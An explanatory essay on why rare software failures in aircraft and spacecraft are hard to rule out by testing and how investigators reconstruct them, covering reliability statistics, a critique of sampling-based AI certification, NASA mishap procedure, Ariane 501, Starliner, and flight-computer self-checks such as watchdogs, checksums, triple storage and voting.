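Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed higher reliability had to add separate protection. Aircraft designers can similarly add an independent monitor, but they must calculate its contribution to reliability separately.

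Measuring reliability can be practical for less extreme targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore warns that engineers who could quantify reliability but merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### Service history

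Aircraft in service provide evidence from real flights, without a simulator. But if a fleet flew its entire 100 million hours without the failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence would still be 46 times the target, and the aircraft would be due for retirement. Those flight hours also apply most directly to the software version that flew. After an update, engineers have to argue that the change added no new fault before they can rely on the earlier hours.

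A good record can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Confidence that the software has no faults

A more promising approach starts from the possibility that the software contains no dangerous fault. Reviews, static analysis and proof can support that belief, but engineers have no good way to convert them into a rate such as one failure in 10 million hours. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) helped to develop what is now known as conservative Bayesian inference, a method for experts who can state only part of a prior distribution. The analyst fills in the rest in whatever way gives the least favourable result.

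Suppose that an expert is 90% sure the software has no dangerous fault and has no opinion about its failure rate if it does. Let θ be that 90%. After *t*<sub>0</sub> failure-free hours, the chance of another *t* failure-free hours is at least

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda (t_0 + t)}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda t_0}}.$$

For another period as long as the test, this comes to 97%, compared with 50% for the engineer who started from ignorance. For a period far longer than the test, it falls to about θ, or 90%. That is surprisingly strong, because a fleet whose software had a failure rate of exactly one in a billion per hour would also have about a 90% chance of running 100 million hours without a failure.

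The 90% is hard to justify. One source of evidence is the developer's record. If a method has produced fault-free software in all *n* of its previous projects, and the expert began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give 90%, and 98 would give 99%. But the expert would have to know that those programs were fault-free, and the new project would have to resemble them closely. Better data on proofs would also help. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

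### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators should certify AI systems against a stated failure probability, with aviation as the model. Their main example is a neural network that detects pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes, with a target of one failure in a billion operating hours. This goes further than aviation regulators do, because they don't require anyone to demonstrate that number for software by sampling.

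In their method, the developer samples images and alters each one with simulated glare, scratches or sensor noise. The developer then estimates how often the altered versions fool the network and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average can be from the true value. For *n* independent samples with values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the necessary *n* in advance, but they don't do so for their own target. If the measured failure rate is zero, 99% confidence requires

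$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18} \text{ images}.$$

At a million images a second, that would take 73,000 years, and each image would need its own set of altered copies.

Most of this burden comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for failures being rare and which Levy and Perl concede is conservative. A pass-or-fail test with no failures would need only 4.6 billion images, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

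But both calculations use a target of one failure in a billion images, whereas Levy and Perl's target is one failure in a billion hours. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misclassified image counted as a failure, the pass-or-fail test would need about 170 trillion images and Hoeffding's inequality about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A braking system that combined several images before acting might need fewer, but the developer would have to show how errors in successive images are related.

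Their method also estimates each image's failure probability by fitting a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores, so its accuracy depends on how well that distribution describes extremely rare cases. In a check on a language model, the estimated robustness was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure probability of one in a billion.

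## How investigators establish what the software did

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so some will happen in flight, and investigators then have to work out what the program did. Commanding the wrong thrust doesn't change the program's code, and the data it was using may have been lost when the power failed. Investigators therefore rely largely on what the vehicle recorded to explain the failure.

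### Who investigates

NASA investigates its own accidents, which it calls mishaps, under directive NPR 8621.1. *Preparing For and Reacting to Residual and Unknown Risk* (French, 2021), a NASA Safety Center briefing, dates the directive to 1966, when a faulty thruster sent the Gemini VIII capsule tumbling in orbit. The most serious class of mishap, Type A, covers a death or permanent total disability, the loss of a vehicle, out-of-control flight, or direct costs of at least $2 million. An investigation is meant to prevent a repeat. Version B of the directive (NASA, 2006) barred managers from using a safety investigation to justify disciplinary action, which gives witnesses less reason to hide their mistakes.

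NASA put version D into effect in July 2020, with an expiry date of 6 July 2025. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements*, from February 2025, reported that version E was close to release. The front page of NASA's safety office lists recently published policies, including one from July 2026, but not version E. That list is partial, so it doesn't settle whether E has replaced D.

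Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation between countries, sets the international rules for investigating civil aircraft accidents. According to IATA's summary, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), the country where an accident happens must investigate it or agree to let another country do so. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator. It should publish a preliminary report within 30 days if the accident attracts wide public attention, and a final report within 12 months if possible.

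The countries of registry, operation, design and manufacture can each send a representative with technical advisers to the investigation. For software, the country of design matters most, because the software's developers and the rigs that can run it are usually there. Investigators from different countries can disagree about the cause. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in January 2023 that a bird or another object had probably struck the sensor.

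The NTSB lets manufacturers help gather facts but keeps them out of the final analysis, according to *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), a U.S. Air Force instruction for military staff who work on such investigations. Companies may propose findings and a probable cause in writing, but only NTSB staff analyse the evidence, and the board votes on the cause in a public meeting. Investigators still depend on the manufacturer for much of what they know about its code.

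### From the wreckage to a recommendation

Suppose ice blocks the airspeed probe on NASA's imaginary research aircraft. The reading drops to zero, the thrust command overflows and turns negative, and the engines go to idle. The aircraft stalls and crashes, and the first people to reach the site don't know why.

Firefighters and paramedics treat the injured and make the site safe. An interim response team then photographs the scene, maps the debris, collects written witness statements and impounds evidence, recording everyone who handles it. For this crash, the evidence would include the flight computers, the telemetry, the source code and the test rig. Nobody should casually switch a recovered computer back on, because its start-up routine may overwrite the record of the fault. Under version B, each NASA centre had to plan in advance where it would store impounded data and how it would retrieve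 data from computers.

A senior official appoints the investigators, usually as a board if the mishap is serious. The board includes specialists in safety and human factors, and a non-voting federal official checks that it follows the directive. Version B prohibited board members from also serving on the contractor's investigation of the same mishap.

The board first defines the outcome it has to explain, then combines recorder data, radar tracks and witness accounts into one timeline. Differences between clocks can put events in the wrong order. For example, if the radar clock runs two seconds behind the flight recorder's, the aircraft may appear to have begun descending before the engines went to idle.

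Next, the board draws a fault tree, a diagram of all the possible causes of each event. The engines could have gone to idle because a pilot pulled the levers back, an engine controller failed, a wire broke or the autopilot commanded it. Investigators keep each branch until evidence excludes it. French explains that NASA developed its method partly to prevent confirmation bias and analysis limited to hardware.

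Once the recorder data has confirmed the autopilot's command, the board investigates why the autopilot issued it. The negative command was the proximate cause of the loss of thrust. It resulted from an overflow in the calculation, which was possible because nobody had limited the shortfall in airspeed. Testing did not reveal the overflow because no test used a reading of zero. If the team had cut such tests to meet a deadline, that decision might be a root cause.

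NASA's investigators check whether each proposed cause came before the effect or at the same time, was necessary for it, and was enough by itself to produce it. The blocked probe meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the aircraft would have survived the same ice with a limit in the code. Investigators therefore also have to include the missing limit as a cause.

Investigators stop asking why when they reach the root causes, including organisational ones, or a normal condition. They also stop if neither NASA nor its contractors could correct the problem, or if the data run out.

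NASA prefers recommendations that eliminate a hazard to those that make it less likely, and ranks warnings last. Correcting the calculation would therefore be better than adding a cockpit message about low thrust. French adds that if investigators recommend that people follow an existing requirement, they haven't found all the causes. If the rules already called for a test at zero airspeed, the board still has to explain why nobody ran it.

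After the report, the responsible organisation writes a corrective action plan, and NASA monitors the work until it can close each action. For this aircraft, that should mean repeating the zero-airspeed test on the corrected software and confirming that every aircraft of the type has the new version.

### The evidence software leaves

A flight recorder mostly stores the computers' inputs and outputs. It may store a thousand or more values, but a flight-control program can have many times as many internal variables. Recorders can also miss brief errors between samples. US rules require large airliners to record airspeed once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second, while flight-control software may recalculate its commands dozens of times a second. If a false airspeed reading lasts 50 milliseconds, a recorder that takes one instantaneous sample per second has a 5% chance of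 recording it, compared with 40% at eight samples per second.

Spacecraft and test aircraft also transmit telemetry, a radio stream of measurements that remains available even if the vehicle is destroyed. The radio link has limited capacity, so engineers must choose before the flight which measurements to send, and they may leave out a variable that investigators later need.

Many flight computers write fault reports to non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. These reports are usually meant for mechanics, so they may contain only a code and a time. A more useful report also includes the values in the processor when the fault occurred. If a crash has damaged the computer, specialists can sometimes remove the memory chip and read it in another machine.

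The board also needs the exact version of the program that was aboard, not just the source code, because a different compiler setting or data table can change what the program does. Investigators can compare the program in the recovered memory, bit by bit, with the developer's archived copy. A mismatch might mean that somebody loaded the wrong version or that a fault corrupted the memory.

Once investigators have the version of the software that flew, they can replay the flight by feeding the recorded inputs to the same model of computer. Real hardware is preferable because a simulation on an ordinary PC may get the timing wrong. Where the recorder took one sample a second, investigators have to estimate the values in between, and those estimates can hide the input that triggered the failure or create a false trigger. A replay that reproduces the failure shows only that the proposed cause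 could have produced it. Investigators need evidence from the flight itself to show that it did, which could include the recorded output of an onboard monitor.

### Ariane 501

The inquiry into the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket had nearly all this evidence. The rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up about half a minute later. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) presented the findings of an independent board that had started work only five weeks earlier.

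Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, units that used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup. They had identical hardware and software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Before launch, a routine in each unit worked out which way was up and which way was north. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

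The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that an operation has failed.

A rough calculation shows why the limit had seemed safe. If the number grew steadily from lift-off and passed the limit of 32,767 after 30 seconds on Ariane 5, it would have been about 6,600 at the same moment on Ariane 4. The number would have reached about 8,700, or 27% of the limit, when the routine ended ten seconds later.

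The developers knew that such conversions could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to help keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But they were wrong about the horizontal variable, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check.

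The overflow needn't have destroyed the rocket, because the alignment routine was no longer doing anything useful. But the specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. Shutting down is reasonable if a random fault has damaged one unit and the other is healthy. On flight 501, both units had the same design fault and received almost the same inputs.

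| Seconds after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| 36.7 | The backup unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| Just afterwards | The main computer treats the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swings the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hasn't occurred |
| 39 | Aerodynamic forces break up the rocket, which then destroys itself as designed |
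| 42 | The last telemetry arrives |

Telemetry quickly led investigators to the two units, but only the first unit to fail, the backup, could transmit its failure details. The active unit's details existed only in its memory, somewhere in about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. Search teams recovered both units, and the memory readouts showed precisely what had failed. The board then confirmed that the code would behave this way and reproduced the shutdown by running the software with the actual trajectory.

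The board considered the cause established beyond reasonable doubt. That seems justified, because the memory came from the flight, the mechanism could be traced in the code, and the simulation showed that the flight's trajectory would trigger it. One anomaly remained unexplained. Starting 22 seconds after the ignition command, the hydraulic pressure that moved the main engine's nozzle varied about ten times a second. The board judged this irrelevant to the loss, and the other evidence accounted for the break-up without it.

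Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by mounting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 launch. Nobody ran this test, partly because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. In the full flight simulations, engineers used software models in place of the real units. French also lists reused designs among the recurrent causes of NASA mishaps, including the 2004 crash of the Genesis sample capsule.

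The board made 14 recommendations. It told the project to switch off the alignment routine at lift-off, put Ariane 5's trajectory into specifications and tests, and run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. It asked for more telemetry after a component fails, so that investigators would depend less on finding debris. It also wanted outside reviewers who would examine the substance of the engineers' arguments instead of checking that verifications had taken place.

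The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. This would probably have saved the rocket on flight 501, since the board described both units as still healthy. The recommendation is riskier as a general rule, because a damaged unit can send wrong but plausible data, as one did on Qantas flight 72 in 2008.

The board also objected to the broader attitude that engineers could consider software correct until somebody showed it was at fault. It favoured assuming software was faulty until the best accepted methods had shown it was correct.

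### What defeats investigators

Unlike Ariane's fault, which occurred on every replay and left a record in two memories, a single event upset may not recur or leave a record. The affected value disappears when the computer overwrites it or restarts, and the chip shows no damage. This makes suspected upsets, such as the one behind an A320's sudden descent in October 2025, very hard to confirm.

Sometimes the necessary data never existed, as with Mars Polar Lander, which sent nothing during its descent. A working recorder can leave a similar gap if it wasn't set up to store the relevant value.

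Faults that depend on timing can be hard to reproduce even when investigators have guessed the cause correctly. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 replays on average, there is a 74% chance that investigators won't see it in 300 replays. They would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A board could therefore discard the right explanation because a set of replays showed no failure.

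Investigators may also get limited time with closed code or have to rely on the manufacturer's description of it. In 2010, for example, US regulators asked NASA whether Toyota's electronic throttle could explain reports of cars accelerating on their own. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no fault that would explain the reports but hadn't proved that none existed. Michael Barr, an expert witness who had studied the code for longer, told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that one flipped bit could stop the task controlling the throttle. Neither investigation proved what had happened in any particular car.

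### Recent cases

The clearest recent software case is the crash of the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter, shortly after take-off in California on 6 April 2026. No one was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both values to predict how strongly the aircraft will respond to a command. Defense One (2026) reports that the company investigated jointly with the Air Force, corrected the software and resumed flights in May. The company's president traced the fault to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). The miscalculation is a proximate cause. It could result from a wrong formula, a bad measurement or an incorrectly entered number, each with a different root cause.

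Starship's flight on 28 September 2026 is not yet evidence about software. The rocket reached orbit for the first time and deployed 26 satellites, but an engine shut down unexpectedly during ascent, and SpaceX cut the flight from about ten hours to three. Xinhua's *SpaceX's Starship ends orbital debut flight early* (2026) gives no cause for the shutdown. An engine can stop because a part breaks, because software correctly shuts it down to prevent worse damage, or because software reacts to a false reading. The FAA's review of a flight-guidance anomaly on the 737 MAX, under way in September 2026, likewise doesn't establish that the software was at fault.

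Boeing's Starliner shows what can happen when earlier inquiries stop too soon. As the capsule approached the International Space Station in June 2024 with two astronauts aboard, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. NASA later brought it back without the astronauts, and a thruster in the crew module failed during the return. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigation's finding that losing that thruster's one remaining backup would have killed a crew.

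When NASA released the investigation on 19 February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised the inquiries into Starliner's two earlier uncrewed flights. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), he wrote that investigators had often stopped at the proximate cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly", and that in some cases they had got even the proximate cause wrong.

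Starliner's 2019 flight may show how a software fault can obscure a hardware problem. A clock error made the spacecraft fire its thrusters far too often, and ten of them failed. The software fault seemed to explain the failures, but tests before the flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Thrusters failed again on the second flight, without the clock error. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

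The investigators named three root causes, all organisational: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, poor systems engineering at Boeing, and a desire to keep two crew transport providers, which led managers to accept more risk. They based their organisational findings on 66 interviews. But when NASA released the report, it said work on the technical root causes was continuing. Until engineers know exactly why the thrusters failed, they can't be sure that correcting the organisation will prevent the next failure. Outsiders can't easily check the technical findings because NASA blacked out many details.

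The case also shows a weakness in the procedure, which starts only when somebody declares a mishap. Starliner's costs were a hundred times the Type A threshold, but the program at first investigated itself, and NASA didn't declare a mishap until 2026, partly out of concern for the program's reputation.

### Leveson's objection to root causes

Isaacman complained that investigators hadn't followed the chain of causes far enough. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects to relying on the chain, arguing that investigators choose where it begins. They tend to stop tracing causes back when they run out of information, reach a familiar explanation or find something they know how to fix, so another team might stop elsewhere. Two of NASA's stopping rules, for missing data and for problems that NASA and its contractors can't correct,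 are open to this criticism.

Leveson also argues that chains of failures are a poor explanation for some software accidents because nothing failed in the usual sense. Mars Polar Lander's sensors detected the movement of the legs, and its software followed its written specification. Ariane's inertial units also shut down as specified. An investigator looking for a broken part would find none, and one looking only for the last programming error might correct it and leave the next one in place.

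Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. Pilots, computers, managers and regulators all control something, and each acts on a model of it that may be wrong or out of date. Accidents happen when their combined control fails to keep the system within safe limits. Her investigation method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), starts with the facts of the accident and a diagram of who or what controlled what. Investigators then ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time, look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and propose improvements.

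Applied to Ariane 501, this kind of analysis might produce the following table.

| Part of the control structure | Mistaken assumption | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit | An exception means broken hardware | A response suited to a design fault |
| Main computer | Data from the active unit describe the flight | Valid data from either unit |
| Supplier of the units | Following the specification is enough | Ariane 5's trajectory |
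| Project partners | Use on Ariane 4 has validated the units | A full simulation with the real units |
| Reviewers | The unprotected variables have enough margin | A written justification in the code |

Adding a check to the conversion would not correct any of these assumptions, and a different exception could have shut down both units the same way.

The Ariane board reached these findings by tracing events backwards from the explosion. Under NASA's method, investigators also continue to organisational causes. The method includes a tool based on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Critics regard that model as too simple and sequential. In *Systems Thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and Accident Analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2014) tested this criticism by analysing a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England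 with an Australian method based on Reason's model, Leveson's approach and a third method. They concluded that all three took account of the wider system. Leveson's reflected systems theory more clearly, but the other two allowed findings to be presented more concisely.

That is a fair defence of chain-based methods when investigators use them carefully, though it comes from one accident and one pair of researchers. Leveson could answer that the Ariane board was unusually thorough, and that CAST makes less thorough investigators ask the same questions. The Starliner inquiries support her view that investigators easily stop too early, but they don't show that a different diagram would have made them continue. A fair comparison would look at whether each method's recommendations prevented later accidents, and it could take decades because accidents are rare. CAST also needs the same physical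 evidence as any other method. If nobody had found Ariane's inertial units in the swamp, investigators using CAST would have had to infer the active unit's failure from the telemetry, the code and the simulations.

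## Self-checks already built into flight computers

Flight computers have checked themselves for decades. The Apollo Guidance Computer, which flew to the Moon in 1969, stored an extra bit with every word of memory to reveal errors, and it restarted itself if its program stopped checking for new work. A self-check consists of a test and a response, and engineers can get either one wrong. In Ariane 501's inertial units, the test worked, but the response was to shut down the processor, which led to the loss of the rocket.

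### The twelve protections NASA requires

SWE-134 requires the project manager to build twelve protections into safety-critical or mission-critical software. NASA's handbook page on SWE-134, *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements*, letters them a to l. The examples below apply them to the imaginary research aircraft's autopilot.

| Item | What the software must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
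| a | Start and restart in a known safe state | After a power cut, the autopilot starts disengaged |
| b | Move safely between known states | It phases in its commands when the pilot engages it |
| c | End its functions in a known safe state | When it disengages, it leaves the elevators steady and sounds a warning |
| d | Require two independent actions for an operator override | The crew need two switches to turn off low-speed protection |
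| e | Reject commands whose order would make them hazardous | It refuses to start the landing flare before it has begun an approach |
| f | Detect unintended changes to memory and recover to a known safe state | It finds and repairs a corrupted speed limit |
| g | Check the integrity of inputs and outputs | It rejects an airspeed of 412 m/s |
| h | Check prerequisites before safety-critical commands | It confirms that the aircraft is flying before it adds thrust |
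| i | Let no single software event or action start an identified hazard | One low airspeed reading can't push the nose down |
| j | Respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazardous event | It stops a runaway elevator before the tail is overloaded |
| k | Handle errors | An overflow triggers a routine written for that purpose |
| l | Be able to put the system into a safe state | It can hand the aircraft to the pilots in steady flight |

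The list has changed little since revision A of the directive in 2009. Revision C extended the list to mission-critical software and dropped two items about labelling safety-critical code.

Some items need interpretation. Read literally, item d could slow down a pilot disconnecting a malfunctioning autopilot, and civil rules require a quick-disconnect button for that purpose. Item f doesn't specify how soon the software must detect a corrupted value, so the hazard analysis has to set the time limit. A check that runs once an hour would fit the wording but would be too slow for a value that controls the elevators.

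### Watchdog timers, checksums and range checks

A watchdog timer is a hardware countdown that the software must restart before it reaches zero. An autopilot that runs every 20 milliseconds might restart a 100-millisecond watchdog on each pass. If the program hangs, the countdown runs out and the hardware resets the computer.

A watchdog can't detect wrong results. An autopilot that reduced thrust whenever airspeed was low would still restart the countdown on time. Programmers can also defeat a watchdog by accident, for example by restarting the countdown from a separate routine that keeps running while the main calculation is stuck. A reset doesn't remove a design fault, so the same input may stop the program again as soon as it restarts.

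A checksum is a number the software calculates from a block of data and stores with it. The simplest kind adds up the bytes, so the bytes 12, 200 and 7 give 219. If a particle changes 200 to 201, the sum becomes 220 and no longer matches the stored value. But if one byte rises by one and another falls by one, the sum stays the same and the check misses the error. Flight software often uses a stronger check, the cyclic redundancy check, which performs a kind of long division on the data and stores the remainder. A 32-bit version misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases.

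Checksums work best on data that shouldn't change, such as the program itself. If the program rewrites a value 50 times a second, it would have to recalculate the checksum each time. Checksums also can't reveal a design fault, because a faulty program still has a valid checksum if it is stored correctly.

Range checks reject values outside set limits. They would catch an airspeed of 412 m/s from a sensor that only goes up to 300, but not a reading of zero from a blocked probe, because zero is normal for a parked aircraft. A rate-of-change check could catch the zero if the reading dropped suddenly, since a fall from 110 m/s to zero in 20 milliseconds would mean a deceleration of 5,500 m/s², about 560 times gravity. If ice blocked the probe gradually, the reading might drift at a believable rate, and the software would need a second source of airspeed to detect the error.

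NASA recommends checking outputs as well, before they reach an actuator. In the earlier example, a blocked probe made the thrust command overflow to −25,536. The routine was only supposed to add thrust, so a check that rejected negative commands would have stopped this one, even though nobody had foreseen the overflow.

### Storing a value three times

Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, which stores enough extra bits with each word to repair a single flipped bit. Dewi Daniels points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that this doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache. Daniels, who co-wrote DO-178C, worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. The system had several redundant channels, but EASA also required protection within the software. The developers used a hazard analysis to identify the critical data and stored three copies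 of each value, one with every bit inverted.

Suppose the autopilot stores its minimum airspeed of 100 m/s this way. In binary, 100 is 01100100. A particle then flips the second bit of the first copy.

| Copy | Before the upset | After the upset | Value when read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 01100100 | 00100100 | 36 |
| Second | 01100100 | 01100100 | 100 |
| Third (inverted) | 10011011 | 10011011 | 100 |

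With only the first copy, the autopilot would wait until the airspeed fell below 36 m/s before adding thrust. With three, the software inverts the third copy back and takes a majority vote on each bit:

$$m = (a \land b) \lor (a \land c) \lor (b \land c).$$

The result is 01100100, or 100 m/s, and the software writes it over the damaged copy. On the A380, the software also counted each corruption in non-volatile memory.

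The inverted copy helps when a fault wipes a whole area of memory to zero. Three ordinary copies would all read zero and agree. If one copy is stored inverted, it becomes 255 when flipped back and differs from the other two in every bit. The vote alone would still return zero, but one flipped bit can't cause a disagreement that large, so the software can reject the result and go to a safe state.

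Triple storage fails if upsets hit the same bit in two copies before the software compares them, or if a bit flips in the processor after the vote. It also can't correct a mistake in the original value. If the program wrongly calculates a minimum airspeed of 36 m/s and stores it three times, the copies match and the vote returns the error.

Daniels suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude, and a rough calculation supports this. STCE's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space weather centre, cites a University of Surrey estimate of about 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. Radiation was then nearly ten times its normal level, which implies about six upsets per hour per gigabyte on an ordinary day. At that rate, a flight computer with one megabyte of similar memory would have an upset about every 170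 hours. If 6,000 aircraft each carried one such computer for ten hours a day, the fleet would have about 360 upsets daily. Memory chips vary a lot, and most upsets would hit unused or protected data, but designers can't treat upsets as rare events.

Some protections are just programming habits. Daniels cites a companion document to DO-178C that recommends repeating calculations, rewriting hardware settings often and avoiding tests for exact equality. If a flipped bit changes a loop counter from 49 to 113, a loop that stops only when the counter equals 50 may keep running, but one that stops at 50 or more will end.

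### Comparing computers with each other

In a command and monitor pair, two channels receive the same inputs and calculate the same output, but only the command channel drives the actuator. If their results differ by more than a set amount for more than a set time, the pair disconnects itself and another computer takes over. Both channels disconnect because the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Airbus uses this arrangement in its fly-by-wire computers. It catches most random faults in either channel, but it can miss a design fault that both share, because both can calculate the same wrong output.

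With three channels, a voter can reject the faulty one and the system can keep operating. Because measurements rarely match exactly, designers often have the voter select the middle value. Airspeeds of 101, 99 and 0 m/s give 99, so one blocked probe does no harm. If ice blocks two probes, the readings might be 101, 0 and 0, and the voter selects 0.

In November 2014, as a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbed out of Bilbao, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about the same angle. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The crew had to hold the nose up with the stick.

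### Responding in time

Item j of SWE-134 turns detection into a race. The software has to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out before the hazard develops:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

Suppose an elevator runs away at 20 degrees per second, and the tail can tolerate an error of 5 degrees. The error reaches that limit in 250 milliseconds. If deciding takes 20 milliseconds and the actuator takes 50, detection can take at most 180.

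Engineers would like to use that time to confirm the fault, because noise causes false alarms. If the software takes 50 samples a second and noise spoils one in 1,000 at random, a check triggered by a single bad sample will give a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Requiring three bad samples in a row increases the average interval to about 230 days of continuous operation, but detection takes 60 milliseconds. Requiring ten would nearly eliminate false alarms, but detection would take 200 milliseconds, and the tail would be overloaded before the actuator responded.

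This calculation assumes that each bad sample is an independent accident, which wasn't true of the false touchdown signals on Mars Polar Lander.

### Safe states and safe mode

NASA's examples of safe states, "disarmed", "power off" and "standby", suit an igniter or a motor on a test stand. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so the nearest equivalent for an autopilot may be to disengage smoothly and alert the pilots. Even that is safe only if the pilots can take over in time, which designers can easily misjudge, as Boeing did when it assumed a four-second response.

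For most of a mission, fault protection software can respond to a serious problem by putting the spacecraft into safe mode. The spacecraft then switches off non-essential equipment, keeps its solar panels (if it has them) facing the Sun, and waits for instructions. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes the ability to detect faults and compensate for them without people as a requirement for fully autonomous missions. Safe mode meets only the first part of that requirement, because engineers on the ground still have to find the cause of the problem.

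NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach it, but the team restored normal operations within three days. For the flyby, engineers had programmed the probe to recover from faults and continue its observations, because it would have been far past Pluto before they could respond. Landing on a planet is even harder, because a lander that stops controlling its descent will crash.

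### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

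An A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes a service report in which JetBlue used flight recorder data to identify ELAC 2 as the cause of the pitch-down. According to preliminary information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

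On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identifies one vulnerable combination, the ELAC B computer running software standard L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer wasn't affected.

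EASA and the FAA made the alert mandatory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed work before each one's next passenger flight. Airlines returned them to the previous standard, L103+, by loading the old software or swapping the computers. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026) lists about 550 affected aircraft in the United States and estimates three hours of labour, costing $255 in total, for each. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed modification (Airbus, 2025).

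### What is known about the cause

Investigators have the aircraft's recorders and watched specialists examine the ELACs at Thales, the manufacturer. The pitch-down is well established, and Airbus has identified a vulnerability in L104. It is less certain that a particle triggered that vulnerability on flight 1230. STCE reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a single event upset. Elimination is a reasonable method for an event that leaves no trace, but it works only if the causes considered include the correct one.

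The reference to intense solar radiation is also doubtful. *Expert comment* (Ryden and Dyer, 2025), by two radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, calls it "somewhat puzzling" because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. STCE considers a cosmic ray more likely. If so, aircraft with L104 were exposed on every flight, and grounding them only during solar storms would not have been enough.

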